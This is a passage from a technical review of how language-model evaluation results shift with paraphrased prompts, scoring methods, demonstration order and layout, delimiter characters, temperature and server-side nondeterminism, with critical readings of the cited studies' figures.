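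Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had memorized some of the original questions, which have been public for years, and that rewording removes this advantage. They found more losses on older benchmarks, but the correlation of −0.33 across six benchmarks is not statistically significant. Navarro Carranza, in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two 7-billion-parameter models lost accuracy on reworded science questions, and also connects the loss with memorization.

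Faulty paraphrases would produce the same pattern. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". In HellaSwag, one of their benchmarks, the model must choose the right continuation of a passage, so completing the passage could spoil the question. As evidence of the paraphrases' quality, they report that models gave a larger number of distinct answers as paraphrases were added. But adding versions can never lower that number, and bad paraphrases raise it just as good ones do. The researchers left manual checks to future work, so for now the 5-point loss is best read as the combined effect of new wording, lost memorization and rewriting errors.

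### How much of the variation comes from the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the instability seen in earlier studies came from the models or from unsuitable scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates each and greedy decoding. They scored the replies both with each benchmark's conventional rule-based method and with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply and decided whether the reply matched the reference.

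For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options as the next piece of text, rather than reading a reply. This works if the template ends in "Response:" and the model is about to write a letter. But one of the 12 templates asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option B". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", and the probabilities of the letters at that point may have little to do with the answer it then gives. Other templates number the options instead of lettering them. The templates therefore differ in more than wording, and the scoring rules penalize some of these differences.

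On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the rules, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge its mean was 90% and its standard deviation 0.005. (Hua and colleagues also mention a range of 17 points under the judge, but with 12 templates and that standard deviation the range cannot exceed about 2.5 points.)

The table below gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under both templates. Both correlation columns use the same models. The last column comes from human raters, who checked one model's answers on each benchmark.

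| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rules | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The judge made rankings more stable on four of the five benchmarks that allow a comparison. On GPQA, which has difficult science questions, the order of four models still changed often (correlation 0.50). Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for GPQA, but that figure includes three commercial models that only the judge could score. Adding models that are clearly better or worse than the rest raises the correlation even if the original four keep changing order.

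The results on MATH show that rules can score answers as well as a judge. The scoring program for MATH simplifies expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equivalent. The rules for NarrativeQA instead count shared words, so "Fifty years" earns only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

This criticism applies well to some of the earlier work. Mizrahi and colleagues scored the BIG-bench tasks by exact string matching, and a score of 8% on a choice between two words, far below chance, suggests that many replies were not in the expected form. They also added an example of the answer format to every BIG-bench Hard prompt. Rankings were steadier there than on LMENTRY, although the tasks and the set of models also differed. The criticism applies less to Lunardi and colleagues, who kept the answer-format instruction the same in every version of a question.

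Results can also vary with the choice of judge and the instructions it receives. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation for one of the tested models fell from 0.020 to 0.005, although the model's replies were the same. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared three wordings of a judge's instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, judging each answer as a whole, was right 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the wording. Instructing it to split the answer into separate claims lowered its accuracy to 78%, a larger effect than that of the wording.

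Variation also remains in some studies that use a judge throughout. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, had a model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, collected one reply to every version from Alibaba's Qwen-plus, and had Grok 4 Fast score the replies from 1 to 100. Scores varied across the 11 versions of each instruction, and they varied less for instructions with a higher average score. The researchers call this a scaling law, but a simpler explanation is that scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary. Only some of the variants are true paraphrases. Others add vague conditions, typing errors or unrelated background, so the study does not isolate the effect of wording.

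### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues conclude from their human ratings that templates "have minimal impact on the answer correctness", but the ratings support a weaker claim. Three students marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, 3,600 answers in total. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions and varied with the template for the other 27%.

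Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed from template to template, yet 14% of the sampled questions switched between right and wrong at least once. The gains and losses cancelled, as in the 100-question example of the previous section. On GPQA, correctness changed for 48% of the questions. The sample is small, so the true figure could be between about 34% and 62%, but rater error is unlikely to explain the changes because the student raters agreed closely on GPQA. They agreed less on NarrativeQA, so some of the apparent changes there may be rating errors.

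People comparing models on a benchmark can therefore worry less about the wording of the template, provided the scoring is good, but wording can still affect the answer to a single difficult question.

Several scores measure agreement between answers directly. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) defines paraphrase consistency, for greedily decoded answers, as the share of rewordings that lead to the most common answer:

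```
PC@k = (number of paraphrases with the most common answer) / k
```

If five of six paraphrases give "B" and one gives "A", PC@6 is 0.83, but the question fails under strict agreement. Barrie and colleagues' Prompt Stability Scoring, which is based on Krippendorff's alpha, serves a similar purpose for text labelling.

Differences in accuracy explain much of the difference between models' consistency scores. *FormInv* reports that nine models were consistent on 50% to 82% of mathematical items, with about six paraphrases per item. If success on each paraphrase were independent, accuracies of 89% and 97% would produce consistency scores of 50% and 83%. Observed consistency was about 9 points higher than independence would predict, because failures clustered on certain items. No model was best on every family of paraphrases, so the choice of families affects which model ranks first.

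Rewording the prompt can also change the results when researchers use models to label data. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a model to judge whether work tasks are exposed to automation, then had GPT-5.4 reword the instructions three times. In a sample of 1,000 tasks, between 84% and 89% of the yes-or-no labels stayed the same. On a finer scale, 96% to 98% of the tasks moved by at most one step, so most of the changed labels were probably borderline cases.

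### Answers that software cannot read

When an LLM judge accepts a correct answer in an unexpected format, it measures the model's knowledge. But a program that needs a label may stop, repeat the request or store the wrong value if it receives a paragraph.

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), Maiti and Chowdhury measured the content and format of models' replies separately. Eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters sorted 4,000 news items into four categories. They had to reply in JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs, with a label, a short quotation from the text and a list of three key phrases. The researchers wrote one original prompt and three paraphrases of it, and ran each version three times.

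The table shows how often a program could extract valid JSON from the replies of three of the models. Its second column comes from comparing the printed prompts.

| Prompt | Calls the key phrases a "list" | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 98.6% | 94.7% | 97.1% |
| Paraphrase 1 | No | 31.2% | 14.8% | 96.0% |
| Paraphrase 2 | Yes | 97.9% | 27.8% | 97.5% |
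| Paraphrase 3 | No | 30.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% |

Qwen chose the same category under each paraphrase as under the original prompt 94% to 95% of the time. With the original prompt, it produced valid JSON in all three runs for 98% of the news items, so random variation between runs does not explain the loss of valid JSON under the paraphrases.

Maiti and Chowdhury describe their paraphrases as preserving every requirement, but Qwen failed on exactly the two that no longer contain the word "list". In the failed reply they print, the three key phrases appear without the square brackets that JSON requires around a list. The reply is invalid, and a better model would have added the brackets, but the paraphrase had removed useful information, so the failure is not purely an effect of style. The missing word does not explain the results for LLaMA-3, which failed on paraphrases 1 and 2 and did well on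 3. Mistral and several other models handled all four prompts.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found a more drastic failure. They wrote five variants of each of 150 requests and ran them on five compact models at temperature zero. Where the original task called for a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered the variants in conversational prose. Only about 22% of the replies to such variants contained the correct label anywhere. Liu and Meng say that the other 78% fell outside the set of permitted answers. That would mean no reply gave a permitted but wrong label, which is hard to believe, so the 78% probably includes some of those.

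Better scoring would not fix all of these failures, because a judge or a more tolerant program can recover a correct label from a long reply but not from a reply that gives no clear label. The type of task predicted the failures better than the choice of model did.

Larger models also have trouble following formatting rules. In *Joint Evaluation of Compliance, Planning, and Consistency under Paraphrase*, Bibra, Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek with growing numbers of these rules and reported average compliance of only 0.46 to 0.56. These models and the small ones in the other two studies are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so their failure rates should not be applied to current products.

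Format failures are also easier to prevent than wrong answers. The developer usually writes the format instruction, can try several wordings before release, and can have the program check each reply and ask again if it is invalid. Maiti and Chowdhury deliberately left out such repairs.

### A test on medical questions

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) paraphrased 100 medical examination questions from the MedMCQA benchmark and tested five models on them, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and a medical version of Llama. Some paraphrases replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "fever" with "pyrexia", and others changed the sentence structure.

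With the original questions, 98% to 99% of the responses were valid, compared with about 96% with new vocabulary and 93% to 95% with new sentence structure. New sentence structure also lowered the share of valid responses that followed the instructions, from 97–99% to 90–95%. Alkaeed concludes that minor changes of phrasing can produce harmful medical advice and calls the unpredictability unacceptable. A fall of 4 to 6 points in valid responses is a much weaker finding than this conclusion, and part of the fall could be chance, since the test used 100 questions and the results have no error bars.

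The measurements have other problems. Alkaeed defines the main figure as the share of valid responses but later discusses it as accuracy. The method for finding synonyms picks the term with the most similar numerical representation, and in one case it replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". Two of the models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, are not designed to write free text, and it is unclear how they gave valid responses 98% of the time without further training.

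In one of the printed examples, after a change of vocabulary in the prompt, a model gave the correct diagnosis but named the JSON field "My answer is" instead of "answer". A hospital program looking for the field "answer" would find nothing, though a doctor could still read the diagnosis.

### Training on many wordings

Developers can try to remove a model's sensitivity to wording by training it on several phrasings of each task. Sadrieh compared ways of doing this on four models from the Llama and Qwen families, two with about a billion parameters or fewer and two with 8 billion. Sadrieh trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, which had different types of task and their own templates.

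Sadrieh first asked whether some templates are simply bad or whether different templates suit different questions. The local span of a question is the gap between its best and worst score across templates, and the global span is the gap between the best and worst template's average. The interaction fraction compares the two:

```
interaction = 1 - (global span) / (average local span)
```

In the 100-question example, the two prompts had equal accuracy, so the global span was zero. Sixteen questions flipped, so the average local span was 0.16 and the interaction fraction was 100%. If one template had been worse on all 16 questions, the fraction would have been zero. The fraction averaged 54% across Sadrieh's datasets and models. On average, someone who compared only the best and worst templates would therefore miss more than half of the sensitivity, and choosing a better template could not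 remove that part.

The simplest remedy is to train the model on a mix of all the wordings. A second method penalizes differences in the model's output probabilities between wordings of the same example, and a third pushes its internal representations of those wordings closer together.

Sadrieh's own method changes how training combines what the model learns from each wording. Each training example produces a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the model's parameters. When Sadrieh computed separate gradients for different wordings of the same examples, at least two of them pointed in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters in the smaller Llama model. Ordinary training averages the gradients, which cancels out about a fifth of their size. The new method discards the smallest adjustments, picks the direction with the larger total for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments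 in that direction.

On the two small models, the new method nearly halved the variance between templates on the same question, with little loss of accuracy. This measure leaves out questions that a model gets wrong under every template, so a model cannot improve its score by failing consistently. Mixing the wordings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variance. Penalizing differing outputs and aligning internal representations worked less well, and Sadrieh found that their benefits did not carry over from the training tasks to new ones.

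Some gains can therefore extend to wordings that were not in the training data, at least in small models where training adjusts every parameter. Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters for the 8-billion-parameter models, and these did not show the same clear improvement. Because the tests changed the task and the templates together, they do not show how a trained model would handle a new wording of a task it was trained on, which is the situation a developer is most likely to face.

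Sadrieh chose Rouge-L as the main score because users receive written replies, and because scoring the model on its most probable answer option can hide changes in what it writes. Rouge-L measures how much of the reference text appears in the reply in the same order, so a correct answer in different words loses points. The halved variance may therefore come from both steadier answers and a steadier format.

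## Experiments that change the demonstrations and their layout

A prompt with demonstrations gives a tester more to change than a bare question does. Suppose a prompt asks a model to classify film reviews:

```
Review: A dull script.          Sentiment: negative
Review: Wonderful acting.       Sentiment: positive
Review: I laughed throughout.   Sentiment: positive
Review: Too long, but moving.   Sentiment:
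```

The tester can remove an example, replace one with another review, move the negative example to the end, give an example the wrong label, or change the layout, such as by writing "REVIEW -" instead of "Review:". Some of these changes barely affect accuracy and others can lower it to chance, but reports often group all five under "few-shot sensitivity".

### Order

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) put four labelled film reviews in the prompt and tried every order. With a 2.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3, reordering the same four reviews could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

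They traced much of this to biases towards certain answers. The model favored whichever label was most common in the examples (majority-label bias) and whichever came last (recency bias). Recency bias could outweigh majority-label bias. When three positive reviews were followed by one negative, nearly 90% of the predictions were negative. The model also favored words that are common in ordinary text. When sorting encyclopedia entries, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two categories were equally frequent.

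Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias and divides it out. The tester replaces the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A", records the probability of each label, and then corrects the probabilities for real reviews:

```
corrected score of label i = p_i(review) / p_i("N/A")
```

In one prompt, the model rated the input "N/A" 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. Calibration divides the model's probabilities for a review by these values. A review rated 60% positive then scores 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer becomes negative. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

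*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy still varied widely with the order of the demonstrations after calibration. Good orders did not carry over between models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next size down. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy was already steady across orders on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the standard deviation was 7.3 points when the model classified sentences as subjective or objective.

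Newer models vary much less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 Nano, a small version of GPT-5. They used ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on 500 test questions per task. Reordering the examples produced an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and replacing them produced 2.3. For GPT-5 Nano, reordering produced 2.3 and replacing produced 2.0, the highest ratio of the two effects among the models tested. Li and colleagues describe GPT-5 Nano as the most order-sensitive model, but three others in their results varied more when the examples were reordered.

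Part of these small deviations would appear even if all orders were equally good. If reordering changed the correctness of 16% of the answers, with gains and losses equally likely, accuracy on 500 questions would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. That noise inflates both figures and makes the effects of order and choice look more similar than they are.

### Choice of examples

Demonstrations can lower a model's performance even when all of them are solved correctly. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) used eight worked logic problems as demonstrations, then added distracting material to some and shuffled their premises, without changing the reasoning or the answers. On the hardest problems, performance fell by 9.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and by 4.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Stronger, more recent large models stayed within about 2% of their original performance.

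### Labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 16 examples to models up to the size of GPT-3. Replacing the examples' labels with random ones lowered accuracy-type scores by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points. Scores also usually fell more when random English words were used as labels, at least when the model predicted the label in the usual way. The demonstrations apparently helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were allowed.

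Random labels in the demonstrations are a milder test than entirely wrong ones, because when there are two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance. GPT-J's score on classification tasks fell by nearly 10 points when every label was wrong.

More recent evidence suggests that labels matter more when the examples resemble the question. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) used nearest-neighbour examples, which are solved cases chosen for their similarity to the new one. With 30% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by 3.9 points if the errors were random and by 7.0 if each wrong label was a plausible alternative. Accuracy was 13.2 points lower when the wrong labels all gave the same rival answer than when they were spread across different answers. Leaving out a doubtful example did less harm than keeping it with a wrong label. These findings are consistent with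 the 2022 result, because a randomly chosen review mostly shows the format, while the label on a nearly identical review is direct evidence about the answer.

Some experiments swap every label in the demonstrations, so that good reviews count as "negative". *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) did this and concluded that small models cannot flip their labels to match. Swapping every label redefines the task and makes the correct answer debatable, so it is not a perturbation in the sense used here. A model that ignores the swap is stable but fails to follow its examples.

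### Number of examples

Adding one example to a prompt that has none can lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-3's average accuracy on the encyclopedia task from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often repeated the example's label. Adding more examples makes less difference once a prompt has several. Min and colleagues found that four examples clearly helped and that using more than eight added little.

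A test that moves from two examples to four is therefore mild. It keeps the label names, the type of text and the layout the same, and those features mattered most in the experiments by Min and colleagues. It also tries only one of the roughly 94 million ordered four-example prompts that a developer could build from a pool of 100 examples. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across such prompts, as in the work by Li and colleagues, two prompts will differ by about 2 points on average, and the best and worst of ten will differ by about 6. This comparison combines results from separate experiments, but passing the test still doesn't show that a model's answers stay the same when the examples are replaced or reordered.

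A prompt variant that adds examples can change the prompt in other ways too. One of the five prompt variants in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) includes three examples. For the reasoning tasks, that variant also rewords the instruction and drops the request to answer with only a letter, so a change in accuracy may not be due to the examples.

### Layout

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only separators, spacing, capitalization and the numbering of options. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts, then tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

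Tiny formatting edits could change accuracy drastically. In a task where the model sorts passages into four types of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would score about 25% if the four types were equally common, so with the colons the model was probably giving most passages the same wrong label, much as GPT-3 did with badly ordered examples.

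The 76-point figure is the largest of several hundred spreads, so the median better represents an ordinary task. The scoring method also affects the results. A single edit changed accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when the model's written reply had to match the answer, and in 11% when the researchers took the most probable option as the model's answer.

Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread to search more layouts with less computation. It uses half its evaluations to look for the best layout and half to look for the worst. At each step, it runs a small batch of questions on the layout that looks most extreme so far, with some randomness in the choice to allow for uncertainty, and updates its estimate. With 320 layouts, the spread between the best and worst accuracy for GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B had a median of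 17 and a maximum of 88, so size alone did not remove the sensitivity to layout. Because the tool searches for extremes, its results show how much an unlucky choice of layout can reduce accuracy, not how much accuracy varies between typical layouts.

### One character between the examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the delimiter, the character that separates one example from the next. They tried a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols on three multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge). On MMLU, the spread in scores across delimiters was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B and 16.1 for Llama-3.1-70B. The spread was smaller on ARC-Challenge, between 1.8 and 10.5 points.

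The line break, which most developers would use, was among the better separators. With Llama-3.1-8B, it gave 52.0% on MMLU and the exclamation mark gave 48.0%, while the other 28 characters gave between 33.7% and 43.7%. The published settings put nothing else between the examples, so a prompt might contain "Answer:B&Which planet is largest?", where the end of the first example is hard to see.

Su and colleagues write that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead. Their full MMLU results do not support this if all models get the same delimiter, because Llama-3.1-8B does not beat both Gemma and Qwen with any of the 30 characters.

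GPT-4o had the largest spread, 45.6 points, but the spread falls to 17.6 points without two characters, the question mark (33.0% accuracy) and the colon (48.9%). The researchers scored GPT-4o's written replies with a filter that, as printed, accepts a letter only before a full stop, a space or the end of a line or reply. A correct reply that began "B: Carbon dioxide" could therefore count as wrong. If GPT-4o sometimes copied the delimiter into its reply, some of the apparent loss is a scoring error.

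To explain the delimiter's effect, Su and colleagues propose that a good delimiter steers the model's attention (how it weights different parts of the input) to the relevant text. They tested this with a task in which the model looks up a key in a list and returns the matching value. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. They also scored the correct key's influence by removing parts of the input and measuring how the output changed. This score was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. But a model must depend on the key to answer correctly, so the higher score may simply reflect higher accuracy.

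Their remedy is to name the delimiter in a line at the start of the prompt. The table compares results without and with this line. The spreads with the line are calculated from the accuracies printed for each delimiter character, and the MMLU averages are corrected for a row of swapped labels in the original.

| Benchmark | Model | Average accuracy, without → with | Spread, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
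| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 → 42.7 | 18.3 → 17.5 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 → 63.9 | 23.5 → 15.7 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 → 76.5 | 16.1 → 16.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 → 49.2 | 5.8 → 6.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 51.5 | 1.8 → 6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-70B | 68.7 → 70.2 | 2.6 → 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 → 57.8 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7 → 83.1 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
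| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2 → 77.8 | 40.0 → 17.9 |

Average accuracy rose in all nine cases, but the spread fell in only five, so Su and colleagues are only partly right to call the remedy a gain in robustness. On CommonsenseQA, the new line also states that multiple-choice questions follow, and this information alone could explain much of the improvement.

Using more examples did not reliably help. When sorting bank customers' requests, Llama-3.1-8B could score 20% or 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples, and the effect persisted from two examples to ten. Even small models can avoid large delimiter effects, however. After Su and colleagues trained the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary instruction data, its MMLU accuracy varied by only about 1 point across all 30 delimiter characters, compared with about 2 points after training with random delimiters.

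### Methods for reducing sensitivity to layout

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies under the same conditions. They tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks, using ten layouts and two fixed examples, and counted a remedy as successful for a model if it significantly reduced the average spread.

Batch Calibration did best, reducing the spread for six of the eight models and raising accuracy for all eight. It resembles the "N/A" method but estimates the bias from real questions. For each label, it averages the log-probability over a batch of questions and subtracts that average from the label's score on each question. This assumes that the labels are about equally common. If 90% of the reviews really are positive, the high average for "positive" mostly reflects that fact, and subtracting it causes errors.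 When the researchers made one label account for 90% of the data, Batch Calibration's performance fell more than any other method's.

Template Ensembles ran each question in five layouts and averaged the probabilities. This reduced the spread for four models but lowered accuracy, because one very bad layout could drag down the average. Training a small set of added parameters on varied layouts greatly improved accuracy but reduced the spread for only one model. Sadrieh likewise found that training only added parameters did not clearly make larger models more stable.

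The method of extracting the model's answer mattered as much as some of the remedies. For Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation across layouts was about 16 points when the researchers scored the answer the model wrote and 1.5 when they took the most probable option. Hua and colleagues had found option probabilities less stable than written answers, but some of their templates did not ask for the letter first. In this study, the answer came straight after the word "Answer" and two examples showed its form, so the probabilities were a good guide to the model's choice. Exact matching of the written answer penalized small differences in format.

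Seleznyov and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, leading models at the time, on ten of the tasks. The spread averaged 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, though it still reached 8 to 10 on individual tasks. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were 16.1 and 19.0. The spreads for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 are far below the 45.6 points for GPT-4o in the delimiter study, which supports the suspicion that two odd characters and a strict filter produced much of that result.

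Hosted models often don't provide their probabilities, so for these two the researchers took the most common answer across layouts. This cut the average spread to 1.8 and 2.8 points and reduced it in 19 of 20 cases, but it required running every question several times.

### Demonstrations and reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, may do better without examples. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave five such models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, worked solutions to related problems. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the models did worse with these demonstrations than without any. Unfamiliar style does not fully explain the drop, because the DeepSeek models had been trained on the same kind of worked solutions.

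*The Curse of CoT* (2025) offers a possible cause. In tasks where a model must infer a rule from examples, performance generally fell as more text came between the examples and the answer, even when that text was meaningless filler. Performance improved substantially when the researchers moved the reasoning in front of the examples. Reasoning models, by design, write a lot of text between the examples and the answer. These experiments used older and mostly small models, so a developer using a current model should include a prompt with no examples in the comparison.

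### Who changes the demonstrations in practice

Chat users seldom supply examples, so these tests matter mainly to developers. If the prompt is fixed, developers can settle all five choices before release. Li and colleagues found that about 250 development questions were enough to pick a good order for the examples, and Sclar and colleagues accept that one well-chosen layout is sufficient for many products.

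A developer who switches to a new model needs to check the choice again, because good orders and layouts often do not carry over. Comparing models with a single layout is unreliable for the same reason, since the layout may suit one model and not another. When Sclar and colleagues compared layouts, the ranking of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B reversed by at least 2 points in 14% of the comparisons.

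Some systems retrieve examples automatically, such as a support tool that looks up similar past tickets for every new request. The examples and their order then change with each question, and some of the examples are mislabelled. *OptiSeq* (2025) reports that the best order also differs between questions, so the developer cannot fix it in advance. The layout stays the same because the software writes it. A realistic test would therefore keep the delimiter and headings fixed, draw new examples from the actual records for every question, and leave the records' errors in place.

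## Experiments that change the temperature or repeat the run

Changing the temperature or repeating the run leaves the prompt unchanged, so these tests measure how much of the model's probability falls on a single answer.

Suppose a model answers a question with one letter, and at a temperature of 1 it gives A a probability of 55% and B a probability of 45%. Greedy decoding picks A every time, so the answer looks stable, but two runs at a temperature of 1 agree only about half the time. The model is equally uncertain in both cases, because the software applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores. The table shows how often two runs agree on this question and on another where the model gives A a probability of 95%.

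| Temperature | A at 55%, B at 45% | A at 95%, B at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 55.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 51.0% | 97.1% |
| 1.0 | 50.5% | 90.5% |

At temperature zero, a tester cannot tell the near coin toss from the confident answer.

With longer answers, greedy decoding can also miss a solution that the model usually finds when sampling. For example, a model might start a problem in one of three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, where only the first leads to a wrong answer. Greedy decoding always takes the first way and fails, while sampling at temperature 1 succeeds 60% of the time.

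Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, ran four open models on coding, mathematics and theory-of-mind questions, typically 1,500 times at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, the success rate either started at 100% at temperature zero and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0%, climbed to a peak and then fell. Many easy questions of the second type peaked at temperatures just above zero, so a little randomness was enough to steer the model away from its wrong answer. Raising the temperature therefore helps on some questions and hurts on others, and average accuracy can stay flat when these effects offset each other.

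The lowest temperature tested was 0.075. The values for temperature zero are based on the assumption that greedy decoding always gives the same output, which is true in theory but often false on a working server.

### Why temperature zero does not repeat exactly

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the sum of many numbers depends on the order in which they are added. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model computes its logits through a huge number of additions that are subject to this rounding.

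Thinking Machines Lab disputes a common explanation that the order varies because the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish at unpredictable times. It quotes a passage giving this explanation from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). When the lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

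They found that the order of the additions depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up the additions differently for small and large batches because different methods are faster for each. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user cannot see or control. The variation requires both batching, which changes the order of the additions, and rounding, which makes the order affect the result. *GYROval* (2026) is therefore only partly right to attribute the variation to batching "rather than floating-point non-associativity".

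A tiny change in the logits can change the output when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case where "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. In another run of the same prompt, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%.

To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a count of distinct texts overstates how much the content varied.

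The researchers then rewrote the three operations that add up numbers (normalization, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The fix makes generation slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with a better attention routine. *GYROval* reports that deterministic serving reduces throughput by roughly a third.

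Checking one or two batch sizes does not establish that a setup is repeatable. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt on Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding in five settings. The output was the same when the prompt ran alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests, but in a batch of eight it differed from token 58 onwards.

Fixing the random seed makes the software draw the same random numbers but does not remove the shifts in the logits, so responses can still vary between runs. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the developer sets a seed.

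### How much identical runs differ

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy varies between identical runs, before the cause of the variation was clear. They ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 points between the best and worst of the ten runs.

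Agreement between runs depended on the task. When the prompt included solved examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions about following directions, but for only 50% of the college mathematics questions. It did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any mathematics question. Runs agreed less when outputs were longer, which is expected if each extra token is another chance for a near-tie between candidate tokens.

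The most dramatic figure in the study by Atil and colleagues is a 72-point difference for Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics. This is the gap between the share of questions the model got right in at least one of ten runs (75%) and the share it got right in all ten (3%), not a difference in accuracy between two actual runs.

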